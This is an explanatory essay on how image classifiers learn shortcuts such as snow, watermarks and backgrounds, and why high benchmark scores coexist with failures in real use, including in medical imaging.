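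The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice one. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple statistical model that used the output of an early layer of a Google network, where the features are mostly edges and colours. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

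Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow in the background and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

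| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. The "before" column is striking on its own, since more than a third of these trained students were willing to trust a model that was detecting snow.

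The researchers had chosen 20 photographs in which snow predicted the label perfectly, but later writers often present the classifier as a natural failure. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cited it as showing that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow. The classifier can't show that, because the photographs were selected to produce this result. It is evidence about what people notice in a classifier, but it is almost no evidence of how often classifiers learn to use snow.

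The same paper does describe a real benchmark shortcut, though in text classification. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94.0% accurate on the benchmark, partly because it used words like "Posting" in the message headers. It was 57.3% accurate on websites about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many of these cues and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the benchmark but rose to 69.0% on the websites.

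### The horse watermark

PASCAL VOC is a benchmark of Flickr photographs showing 20 kinds of object, and its 2007 edition has 9,963 pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a small source tag near the bottom left corner, because those pictures came from the same horse-themed site. The tags appear in both the training and test pictures. According to Samek and Müller, the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the tags for years.

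*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this benchmark: a CNN and an older Fisher-vector classifier, which scores a picture using a weighted summary of its small edge patterns. The researchers made heatmaps by working backwards through each model and dividing its output score among the pixels. On some horse pictures, the CNN's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the tag.

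When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". Like the test with ink on the moles, this is better evidence than a heatmap because only the cue changed. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading the questioner's reactions.

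The difference did not show in the horse scores. The table shows average precision, which measures how well a system ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The middle row is calculated from the scores for birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep.

| Category | Fisher-vector classifier | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Average of the other five animals | 49.1% | 74.6% |
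| Average of all 20 categories | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The two classifiers were about equally good at finding horses but relied on different parts of the picture, an example of what researchers call underspecification. The older classifier trailed the CNN by only one point on horses but by more than 25 on the other animals, which in hindsight was a warning. The tag can't fully explain the small gap on horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures didn't have it. The researchers used a program that sorts heatmaps into groups and found that the older classifier also relied on hurdles and other features of riding competitions.

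The older classifier could easily use the tag because it was designed to keep separate statistics for different parts of the picture, including the bottom left quarter, where the tag usually was. The CNN had also trained on many varied pictures of zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, and that extra training may have protected it as much as its design did.

Deep networks can also learn to use the watermark. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a deep network to separate PASCAL VOC's horse pictures from ImageNet photographs. On some of the pictures, its heatmap highlighted the watermark and little else, and on others it highlighted bars and fences.

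The CNN that ignored the tag had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding around the pictures. It needed square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels along the edge, which for aeroplanes usually produced a plain blue strip. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only with the sorting program. They could not have found it in the original photographs, because they added the padding when preparing the pictures for the network.

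### Taking ImageNet photographs apart

Benchmark makers can remove watermarks once they know about them, but backgrounds are harder to deal with because every photograph has one. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments, with 450 test photographs in each. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. A program traced the outline of each object, and the researchers used the cut-outs to make new versions of every picture.

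The paper follows one photograph of an insect through these versions, using a common CNN called ResNet-50:

| Version | Object | Background | Labelled "insect"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Insect | Its own | Yes |
| Background only | Removed | Its own | Yes |
| Object only | Insect | Black | No |
| Matching background | Insect | From another insect photograph | Yes |
| Random background | Insect | From a photograph of a randomly chosen class | Yes |
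| Next class's background | Insect | From an instrument photograph | No |

The network detected an insect where there was none and missed one that had nothing around it. But a single picture shows only that such errors can happen.

To see how often it happens, the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the photographs and tested every model on all the versions. The table gives some of the accuracies. In the background-only version used here, tiled copies of a strip of the surroundings cover the object.

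| Trained on | Original photographs | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next class's backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| About four times as many originals | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Background only | 49.1% | 45.8% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 50.3% |
| Matching backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
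| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |

A model trained only on backgrounds classified 49.1% of the original photographs correctly. Two other ways of removing the objects gave accuracies between 40% and 50%. A little of this accuracy may come from the size of the gap left by the object, which is a clue to its class. Apparently for this reason, a model trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

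The fairest measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds is the difference between its scores with matching and random backgrounds, because both sets consist of cut-out objects pasted onto other pictures and have the same rough edges. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of photographs explained the smaller gap, but neither had much effect.

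The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. With the matching backgrounds as a control, about 14 points of the drop can be traced to cutting and pasting or to losing details of the original scene, and six to a background of the wrong class. Without that control, the whole 20-point drop would seem to come from the backgrounds.

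### The 35% and 87.5% figures

Xiao and colleagues estimated that the model trained on the smaller set of originals needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly. They counted a photograph if the model classified the original correctly but got the same object wrong on a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because it includes failures caused by cutting and pasting, and the model's accuracy was 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on matching ones.

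They also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, since the search could try many backgrounds on each object and needed only one to work. If each of 2,000 backgrounds had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading a model about a given object, the search would succeed for about 86% of objects ($1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$), even though a randomly chosen background would almost never cause an error. In the real experiment, some backgrounds were much more misleading than that. The most effective insect background made the model label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

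The last two rows of the training table suggest that a high score doesn't require much reliance on backgrounds. Both models trained on pasted pictures, but only one could use the background to predict the label. The other scored 73.2% on the original photographs, 1.8 points below the first, but beat it by 20 points on random backgrounds. Among the pneumonia models, too, the one that relied on the shortcut did slightly better on the ordinary test.

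### Better models and backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also compared networks with different ImageNet scores. Those with higher scores tended to be better at naming the class from the background alone, but misleading backgrounds also caused them fewer errors. Of five networks trained on ImageNet, the weakest scored 67.9% on ImageNet and 15.7% on backgrounds alone, and random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points. The strongest scored 80.0% and 20.6%, with a drop of 7.8 points. The three in between didn't follow a consistent order. The pattern was clearer among five networks trained on the nine classes. From the weakest to the strongest, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% to 45.7%, while the drop caused by random backgrounds shrank from 22 points to 13.

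These two trends can seem contradictory, but a better model may extract more information from every part of a picture, including the object. A simplified example treats the object and the background as independent pieces of evidence, so that their odds multiply:

$$\text{combined odds} = \text{odds from the object} \times \text{odds from the background}.$$

A better model can use the background more than a weaker model does and still be misled by it less, if it gets even more from the object. For example, an image might show an insect pasted in front of a concert stage. For a weak model, the insect might favour "insect" by 4 to 1 and the stage might favour "instrument" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 for "instrument", so the model picks "instrument". For a better model, the stage might favour "instrument" by 8 to 1 and the insect might favour "insect" by 50 to 1. The combined odds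 are then about 6 to 1 for "insect".

Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy across their models rose more slowly on background-only pictures than on pictures of objects pasted onto other backgrounds. Progress on ImageNet by 2020 had therefore come partly from better recognition of objects, but the background still affected every network they tested.

### When using the background is a mistake

People also use context, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that a person may need the background when an object is blurred or distorted. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) reported experiments in which people quickly learned which objects went with which surroundings, and used this to infer objects they couldn't see. Unusual surroundings can also make objects harder for people to recognise, so a classifier that does somewhat worse on odd backgrounds may only be doing what a person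 would. Xiao and colleagues thought their models relied on backgrounds more than people do, but they inferred this from how recognisable most ImageNet objects are.

The formula above helps separate sensible uses of context from errors. If a distant brown shape looks as much like a rock as a cow, and the pasture around it makes a cow 20 times as likely as a rock, "cow" is a good answer. A clear view of a cow is much stronger evidence, perhaps 10,000 to 1. Even if a beach makes cows 100 times less likely, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of a cow. A classifier that returns no animal for a clearly visible cow on a beach has given too little weight to the cow or too much to the beach.

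Classifiers can also use context as a shortcut that fails in real use. The source tag is the extreme case because it was linked to horses in only one collection of pictures. Water is usually evidence of a boat, but it doesn't help a classifier recognise one in a boatyard. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their older classifier relied on water to recognise boats. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", while the CNN still used the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat.

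Using the background can make a model less useful even when the model gives it the right weight. Suppose a railway company installs a camera to detect cattle on the line. Cows are rare on railway tracks, so the model will make fewer errors overall if it requires stronger evidence before reporting one. But it will also miss more of the cows the company bought the camera to detect, and a missed cow does far more harm than a false alarm.

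### Backgrounds and newer models, 2025 and 2026

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the cut-and-paste approach with 35 models, including recent classifiers and the vision-language model CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in others that ranged from closely related to the originals to unrelated. They measured how related two classes were by how similarly ten existing classifiers represented them. Every model did worse as object and background became less related, dropping by about 9 to 19 percentage points in total. Six representative models still picked the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories 13.3% of the time on average when the picture contained no object, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

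The drop in accuracy persisted when the researchers controlled for the pasted object's size and position and for visible edges. But it depended on how they measured relatedness, and measures based on word meanings gave different curves. With some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the background.

One of the networks mislabeled some pictures even though many parts of each picture had produced the correct label internally. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct label was among the network's top five. A rule that sometimes replaced the network's first choice with its second raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers had tuned the rule on the same pictures. Such a network seems to detect the object but then choose the wrong label when it combines the evidence into a single answer.

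Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have similar trouble. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) began with 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. They then asked about different objects in the same photographs, such as a vehicle at a baseball game instead of a bat. The scores of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, not far above guessing.

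However, questions about the same photographs can differ in difficulty. A bat at a baseball game may be in plain view while a vehicle is far away. The full benchmark of 2,000 questions allows a better comparison. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on it, and the best of the 18 models scored 79.6. The researchers also compared objects of similar size with those in an older benchmark, which asks about objects that fit the scene better. GPT-5's success rate in finding objects that were present fell from 94% to 84% for large objects, from 88% to 72% for medium-sized ones and from 78% to 68% for small ones. These drops are a more believable estimate of the effect of context than the fall to 60. They still don't show how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use, because the benchmark deliberately selects present objects that don't fit the scene and absent objects that would. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025,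 so newer models may do better.

Counting tests show a related problem. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five models to count features of familiar things in altered pictures. Removing the background raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, perhaps because less in the picture prompted the usual answer. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) also tested people, which most background studies have not done. On pictures such as a rabbit with four ears, people counted correctly 97.5% of the time and 16 models averaged 49.5%. On ordinary pictures, people scored 98.9% and the models 91.6%. The misleading cue here was knowledge of the animal itself, so the result doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds, but it does show models overriding plain visual evidence where people rarely do.

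Researchers are trying to remove this reliance through training. Li and colleagues trained one model on 600 questions like those in their benchmark, and its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attempts to remove links between objects and backgrounds that models have already learned. Deleting the background does not help every model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly with the scene masked out and 62% with it visible, but InternVL did better with the scene visible.

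## How high scores and these failures coexisted

The husky classifier relied on snow because its makers chose photographs that would make it do so. Nobody intended the other failures described so far, and most occurred in models with good scores. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | In use or only studied | Score it was known for | What differed in use | How the fault came to light | Who bore the harm | What followed |
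|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | In use | None published; a CNN had just passed the human score on ImageNet | Users' own photos and open-ended labels | A user's tweet | Black users | A block on the label, still in force in 2023 |
| Services that label faces male or female | In use | 88% to 94% correct overall | More darker-skinned women than in older benchmarks | An outside audit | Darker-skinned women | New versions within seven months |
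| Face matching in Detroit | In use | Not known | A blurry still from a security video | A wrongful arrest | Robert Williams | A settlement that limits arrests based on a match |
| Household object recognition | In use | None published; a research model with the same weakness scored 78.8% on ImageNet | Poorer homes | A test by Facebook researchers | Probably users in poorer homes | No known repeat of the test |
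| Eye screening in Thailand | In use, during a trial | 97% sensitivity, 96% specificity | Many photographs too unclear to grade | Researchers watching nurses | Patients sent on needless journeys | Specialist review of rejected photographs |
| Skin cancer classifier | On sale; fault shown by experiment | AUC 0.969 without ink | Ink beside the mole | Pictures of the same moles with and without ink | No known patient | Advice to photograph before marking |
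| Pneumonia model | Only studied | AUC 0.931 | A new hospital | An external test | Nobody | No use on patients |
| Collapsed-lung model | Only studied | AUC 0.87 | Untreated patients, who have no drain | A radiologist reading its errors | Nobody | A product with separate drain labels avoided the gap |
| COVID-19 detectors | Only studied | AUC above 0.99 | Sick and healthy patients at the same hospital | External tests and edited X-rays | No known patient | A review found none of 62 models fit for clinical use |
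| Camera-trap classifier | Only studied | 81% correct at training sites | New sites | Tests on cameras held out of training | Nobody directly | Systems that find the animal before naming it |
| Horse classifier | Only studied | Average precision 80.5% | Pictures without the source tag | Heatmaps, then moving the tag | Nobody | Publication in 2019 |
| ImageNet classifiers | Only studied | 96.2% on nine broad classes | Backgrounds from another class | Cutting and pasting objects | Nobody | Similar tests of newer models |

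The headline score did not reveal the fault in any of these cases. People found the faults by using the products, by reading a model's errors, or by changing something that the original test had kept fixed, such as the hospital or the background. The clearest harm to particular people was in the Google Photos, Detroit and Thailand cases. In Detroit and Thailand, much of that harm came from how the police and clinics used the software's output.

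A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail in real use for several reasons. It may rely on a shortcut that also works on the test images. Its average score may hide poor results for a small group. The task in use may differ from the one tested, and models with equal test scores may behave differently elsewhere. These explanations overlap, and several can apply to one case.

### Shortcuts that also work in the test

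In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gave the best-known general account of shortcuts. They sorted the rules a network might learn by which images each rule works on. Some rules work only on the training images. Others also work on new images from the same source, and a few of those work on images from other sources too. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new images from the same source, and so pass the internal test, but fail on images from other sources.

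One demonstration used simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original arrangement: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would assume the task was to judge by shape, but nothing in the training pictures established that.

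This account explains the failures of the COVID-19 detectors and the horse classifier very well. It also explains the pneumonia model, whose internal score rose because hospital and disease were correlated in both the training and test X-rays. It probably explains part of the camera-trap gap. It does not explain the rejected photographs in Thailand, and nobody outside Google knows whether it explains the gorilla label.

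Geirhos and colleagues also called it a shortcut when a model does well on the majority but has high error rates for a small group. That makes the term too broad to be useful. A model can do badly on a group because it was trained on few examples, without any misleading cue, and that problem needs a different remedy.

They recommended assuming that a model has learned a shortcut whenever a shortcut would adequately explain its score. This is sensible, but it requires checking which results the shortcut can explain. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital alone could explain most of the pneumonia model's pooled score, but it can't explain the model's accuracy within a single hospital system.

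### Groups that an average conceals

If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test images and has an error rate $e_g$, the overall error is

$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g.$$

Suppose one group makes up 2% of the images. If the model is wrong on 5% of every group, the overall error is 5%. If it is wrong on 30% of the small group and still on 5% of the rest, the overall error is

$$0.02 \times 30\% + 0.98 \times 5\% = 5.5\%.$$

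The small group now has six times as many errors, but the total error rate has risen by only half a percentage point. In a test of 1,500 images, that is about 82 errors instead of 75, a difference that chance could easily produce. The small group's 30 images would show the change far more clearly, with about nine errors instead of one or two. A model with a true error rate of 5% would do that badly only about once in 100,000 tests. So the test set may already contain the evidence, provided that someone has recorded which images belong to the group.

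Choosing models by their average error can even make results worse for a small group. Suppose the group makes up 2% of cases, and a new version of a model raises the error on it from 30% to 50% while lowering the error on the other 98% from 5% to 4.4%. The overall error falls from 5.5% to 5.3%, so the new version is chosen.

The face services are the clearest example. On a benchmark with as few darker-skinned women as IJB-A (4.4%), IBM's 34.7% error rate for them would have added only about 1.5 points to its overall error rate. The collapsed-lung model also neglected a group, and that group mattered most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues pointed out that serious disease is usually less common than mild disease, so the cases with the least weight in an average are often the most dangerous.

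Group labels are often missing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the information developers have.

The formula explains why nobody noticed a group's errors, but not why the group had so many. It also explains little about the camera traps, where average performance got much worse at new sites, or the pneumonia model's drop in Indiana.

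### A different task in use

In other cases the score was accurate but measured something narrower than what users cared about. The Thai eye-screening system is the best example, because its 97% sensitivity applied only to photographs clear enough to grade.

Google Photos differed from ImageNet in that its labels were open-ended, many of its pictures showed people, and one kind of mistake was far worse than the rest. Detroit's police also changed the task, by treating a ranking of similar faces almost as an identification.

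A change of task doesn't explain the skin classifier's errors on moles marked with ink, or the camera-trap failures. Doctors wanted the same answer about a mole with or without ink, but the classifier's answer changed. With the camera traps, the animals and the list of species stayed the same.

Calling a score "human-level" made such changes easy to overlook. Geirhos and colleagues described the common assumption that a program that performs like a person must also work like one. A person who can name 1,000 kinds of object can also say when a photograph is too blurred to judge, and knows which mistakes are insulting. Buyers may therefore not think to ask whether a classifier has these abilities too.

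### Models that tie on the test

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models that score about equally well on an internal test but behave differently in use, a possibility the explanations so far have left out. They called such a procedure underspecified, a term taken from problems with too little information to determine a single answer, such as two equations with three unknowns. In the stars-and-moons example, the shape rule and the position rule score equally well, so something other than the score determines which one the network learns.

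Models with nearly the same benchmark score can perform differently on altered pictures, often because of chance in training. Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a "seed". D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

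The same team then tested two medical models designed for real use. The first graded retina photographs for diabetic eye disease and resembled the Google system used in Thailand. The team made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They tested these on 3,712 ordinary test photographs and on 287 from a fifth type of camera, which had supplied no training images. The ten AUCs varied more on the fifth camera, and a statistical test that allowed for the extra noise in the smaller set found the difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave well-matched probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could therefore have received a better or worse model depending on the random starting values, and the developer's usual test would not have shown which.

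The second model identified skin conditions from photographs. The researchers again made ten versions and compared their accuracy within each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. They then repeatedly shuffled the skin types among the pictures and measured the variation again to see whether the versions differed more than chance would predict.

| Skin type | Pictures | p-value for the variation between versions |
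|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and only slightly. Even if the seed made no difference, four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower ($1 - 0.97^4 \approx 0.11$). D'Amour and colleagues called these results exploratory. The eye experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one unfamiliar camera.

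"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failures, in which the wrong rule predicts the training labels so well that any model with the best possible score must use it. The paper puts the skin classifier's reliance on ink in this second group. A doctor who marks a mole may know things that the picture doesn't show, so ink in the training images can add real information about the diagnosis. This assumes that ink was more common on the melanomas in those images, which the ink study suggested but did not show.

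Retraining a model several times helps identify the cause of a failure. If every copy fails in the same way, the data or the design is probably at fault, but if only some copies fail, the training procedure is underspecified. By this test, underspecification explains only a small part of the larger drops. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies all did badly, averaging 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

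Of the cases in the table, the horse classifier comes closest to a tie, since its score nearly matched that of a CNN that did not use the tag. But the two models differed in design and training, so a developer choosing between them had more to compare than random seeds. The COVID-19 detectors fit the structural description better, because the source of each X-ray predicted the label perfectly.

### What more data from the same source can fix

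Collecting more images from the same source leaves a shortcut as useful as it was before. In the camera-trap study, for example, Beery and colleagues gained little accuracy at new sites when they quadrupled the number of pictures from the old ones.

More images do help some groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference in error between groups into three parts. One part, variance, comes from having too few examples, so that a different sample would have produced a different model. Another, bias, comes from a type of model that suits one group better than another. The last, noise, comes from missing information, as when a collapsed lung is too faint to see on an X-ray. They modelled a group's error after training on $n$ of its members as

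$$e(n) = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where the first term shrinks as the data grows and $\delta$ remains. They tested these ideas on predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, so the numbers need not carry over to images.

Even when the first term is large, collecting more pictures from the same source is an inefficient way to reduce it. Suppose a group supplies 2,000 of 100,000 training pictures and has an error rate of 30%. More pictures cannot reduce 10 of those points, but the other 20 halve with every tenfold increase in the group's pictures. Cutting the error to 15% would therefore take 200,000 pictures of the group. A developer who kept sampling from the same source would need 10 million pictures in total to get that many, while one who collected pictures of the group directly would need only 198,000 more. Chen and colleagues recommended this kind of targeted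 collection, which often reduced the gap between groups without lowering accuracy.

More training data helps even less when the task changes. With a million more clear retina photographs, a nurse would still not know what to do with a blurred one. Underspecification also persists if the competing rules give the same answer for every new picture. After training on a million more stars and moons in their usual corners, a model could still tell them apart by either shape or position.

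Data from a different source is more promising, but it can introduce a new shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital collection, then trained them again with a second collection added. They tested both versions on patients from both sources, divided into four groups by source and by whether they had the disease. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second source lowered accuracy in the worst of the four groups, even though the test included patients from that source.

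In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed from their hospital and fell for the others, as it would if the model had begun to use the hospital as a clue. Balancing disease rates between the sources often helped, but not always. The worst group did no worse in the other 57% of comparisons, so the results are not a reason to avoid second sources, but developers do have to check each group after adding one.

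Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that merely enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcuts, and the background tests of newer models support this.

### Cases picked because they failed

Researchers and journalists wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, so the table can't show how often a model with a high score fails in use. Reviews that collected studies regardless of their results are a better guide.

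Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. They could directly compare internal and external results in 77 of them. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop. In 60 of the 77, the drop was 10% or less.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms. More than 80% did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. The 24% roughly matches the figures from Kelly and colleagues, which imply a drop of more than 10% in 17 of 77 studies (22%). This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the two reviews cover some of the same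 years and use different measures.

A smaller review of more recent work, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in the six studies of CT and MRI scans that met its criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03. In one study, a program for detecting broken necks kept its sensitivity (85% internally and 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which would mean five times as many false alarms among uninjured patients.

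The objection is therefore right about how often large drops occur. Most published radiology models lost a little accuracy on new data, and the pneumonia model's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was among the worst quarter or so. But the reviews may be too optimistic. Kelly and colleagues suspected that journals favour good results, and only 31% of the studies they reviewed had used external data. An external test would also miss some of the faults in the table, such as the collapsed-lung model's weakness on untreated patients.

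Even if these cases are atypical, they show that a model can have a high internal score and still fail seriously. A hospital that knows only the internal score can't tell whether its model belongs with the majority or with the worst quarter.

### Ordinary bugs and careless data collection

Some of these failures may seem to need no special explanation. Teams that took their COVID-19 cases and healthy patients from different collections made a basic mistake in study design, and the aeroplane classifier relied on padding because researchers had added it. In Google's case, a programming error alone seems unlikely, since CLIP, a different company's model, later gave non-human labels to Black faces more than twice as often as to white ones. It remains possible, because Google never published an account of what went wrong.

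It is fair to call the COVID-19 data collection careless, but that carelessness is how the shortcut got into the images, so the two explanations are compatible. Developers usually notice and fix an ordinary bug because it makes a program do worse on its tests. This mistake pushed the AUC above 0.99, so the teams had less reason to look for a fault.

Carelessness also doesn't explain many of the cases. Zech and colleagues divided their patients properly and used the standard methods of the time. Excluding images with chest drains from a pneumothorax dataset would have left out most of the patients, and photographs of cows usually show fields because cows usually stand in them.

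### The dataset or the learner

Another objection is that a network can only learn what its data contains, so whoever assembled the images is to blame for any shortcut it learns. The pneumonia study supports this, because Zech and colleagues strengthened the shortcut just by dividing the cases differently between two hospitals.

But other experiments kept the data fixed and changed the learner. The network that learned the positions of the stars and moons processed each part of the picture separately. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a CNN could not have taken that shortcut, because it checks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed and got models that performed differently on images from a new camera.

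*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that the training method, and not only the data, can lead models to rely on shortcuts. It considers tasks in which a reliable feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model gains nothing by also using a shortcut. For simple linear models, the paper proves that standard training can still produce a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature. Standard training favours the rule that leaves the largest possible gap between the two classes and the boundary separating them, and using the shortcut can widen that gap. Training that instead aims for the same gap on every example produces a model that uses only the reliable feature. The proof covers models far simpler than a CNN, but *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise found that networks rely on easily available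 features more than is statistically optimal.

Whether shortcuts come from the data alone or also from the learner affects what a developer should try. If they came only from the data, the developer would have to find and remove every shortcut, which is impossible for those nobody has noticed. Changing the learner may help with unnoticed shortcuts, but it can lower average accuracy. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an "irreconcilable tradeoff" between average accuracy and accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

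Avoiding a shortcut does not always lower a model's score on the ordinary test. When Müller and Berens rebalanced their chest X-rays, the model improved on both the ordinary test and the reversed one. D'Amour and colleagues argued that when several models tie on the internal test, choosing one that avoids the shortcut should not lower the score on that test. In a preliminary check, their model for predicting kidney injury from hospital records did equally well on its internal test after they removed the time stamps, which it had been using as a clue. The score is more likely to drop when the shortcut carries information that the rest of the image lacks, as ink might if a doctor used it to mark something suspicious.

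## Whether better benchmark scores brought better performance in use

Despite these failures, image recognition in use may still have improved in general as benchmark scores rose. People who expected this relied on one or more of three claims. The first was that a model's accuracy in use would be close to its benchmark score, so a model that scored 90% would be right about 90% of the time. The second was that models with higher scores would be more accurate in use, even if their accuracy differed from their scores. The third was that a model that beat people on a benchmark would also beat them in use.

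A benchmark can rank models correctly even if it doesn't predict how accurate they will be in use or whether they will outperform people there. Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark and 60% in a clinic, model B scores 90% and 70%, and people score 85% in both places. Both models are 20 points less accurate in the clinic than on the benchmark, but B is still more accurate than A. B is also more accurate than people on the benchmark but less accurate than they are in the clinic.

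### The same task with new images

*Accuracy on the Line*, which described the split between old and new cameras in a large camera-trap collection, also made the best case for ranking models by their scores. It covered more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to large neural networks. For each task, the researchers trained many models on images from one source, tested each model on held-out images from that source and on images from elsewhere, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

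For most tasks, the points fell close to a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new images}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar images}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve. The table gives R², the share of the variation in new-image accuracy that the line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit). CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories.

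| Training images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A test set remade by the original method | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A test set remade by a similar method | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, after earlier training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models with higher benchmark scores were generally also more accurate on new images, but all were less accurate than their scores suggested. Training a model on more images from the same source raised both its benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on new images, but a gap remained between the two. The model was no more accurate on new images than would be expected from its higher benchmark score.

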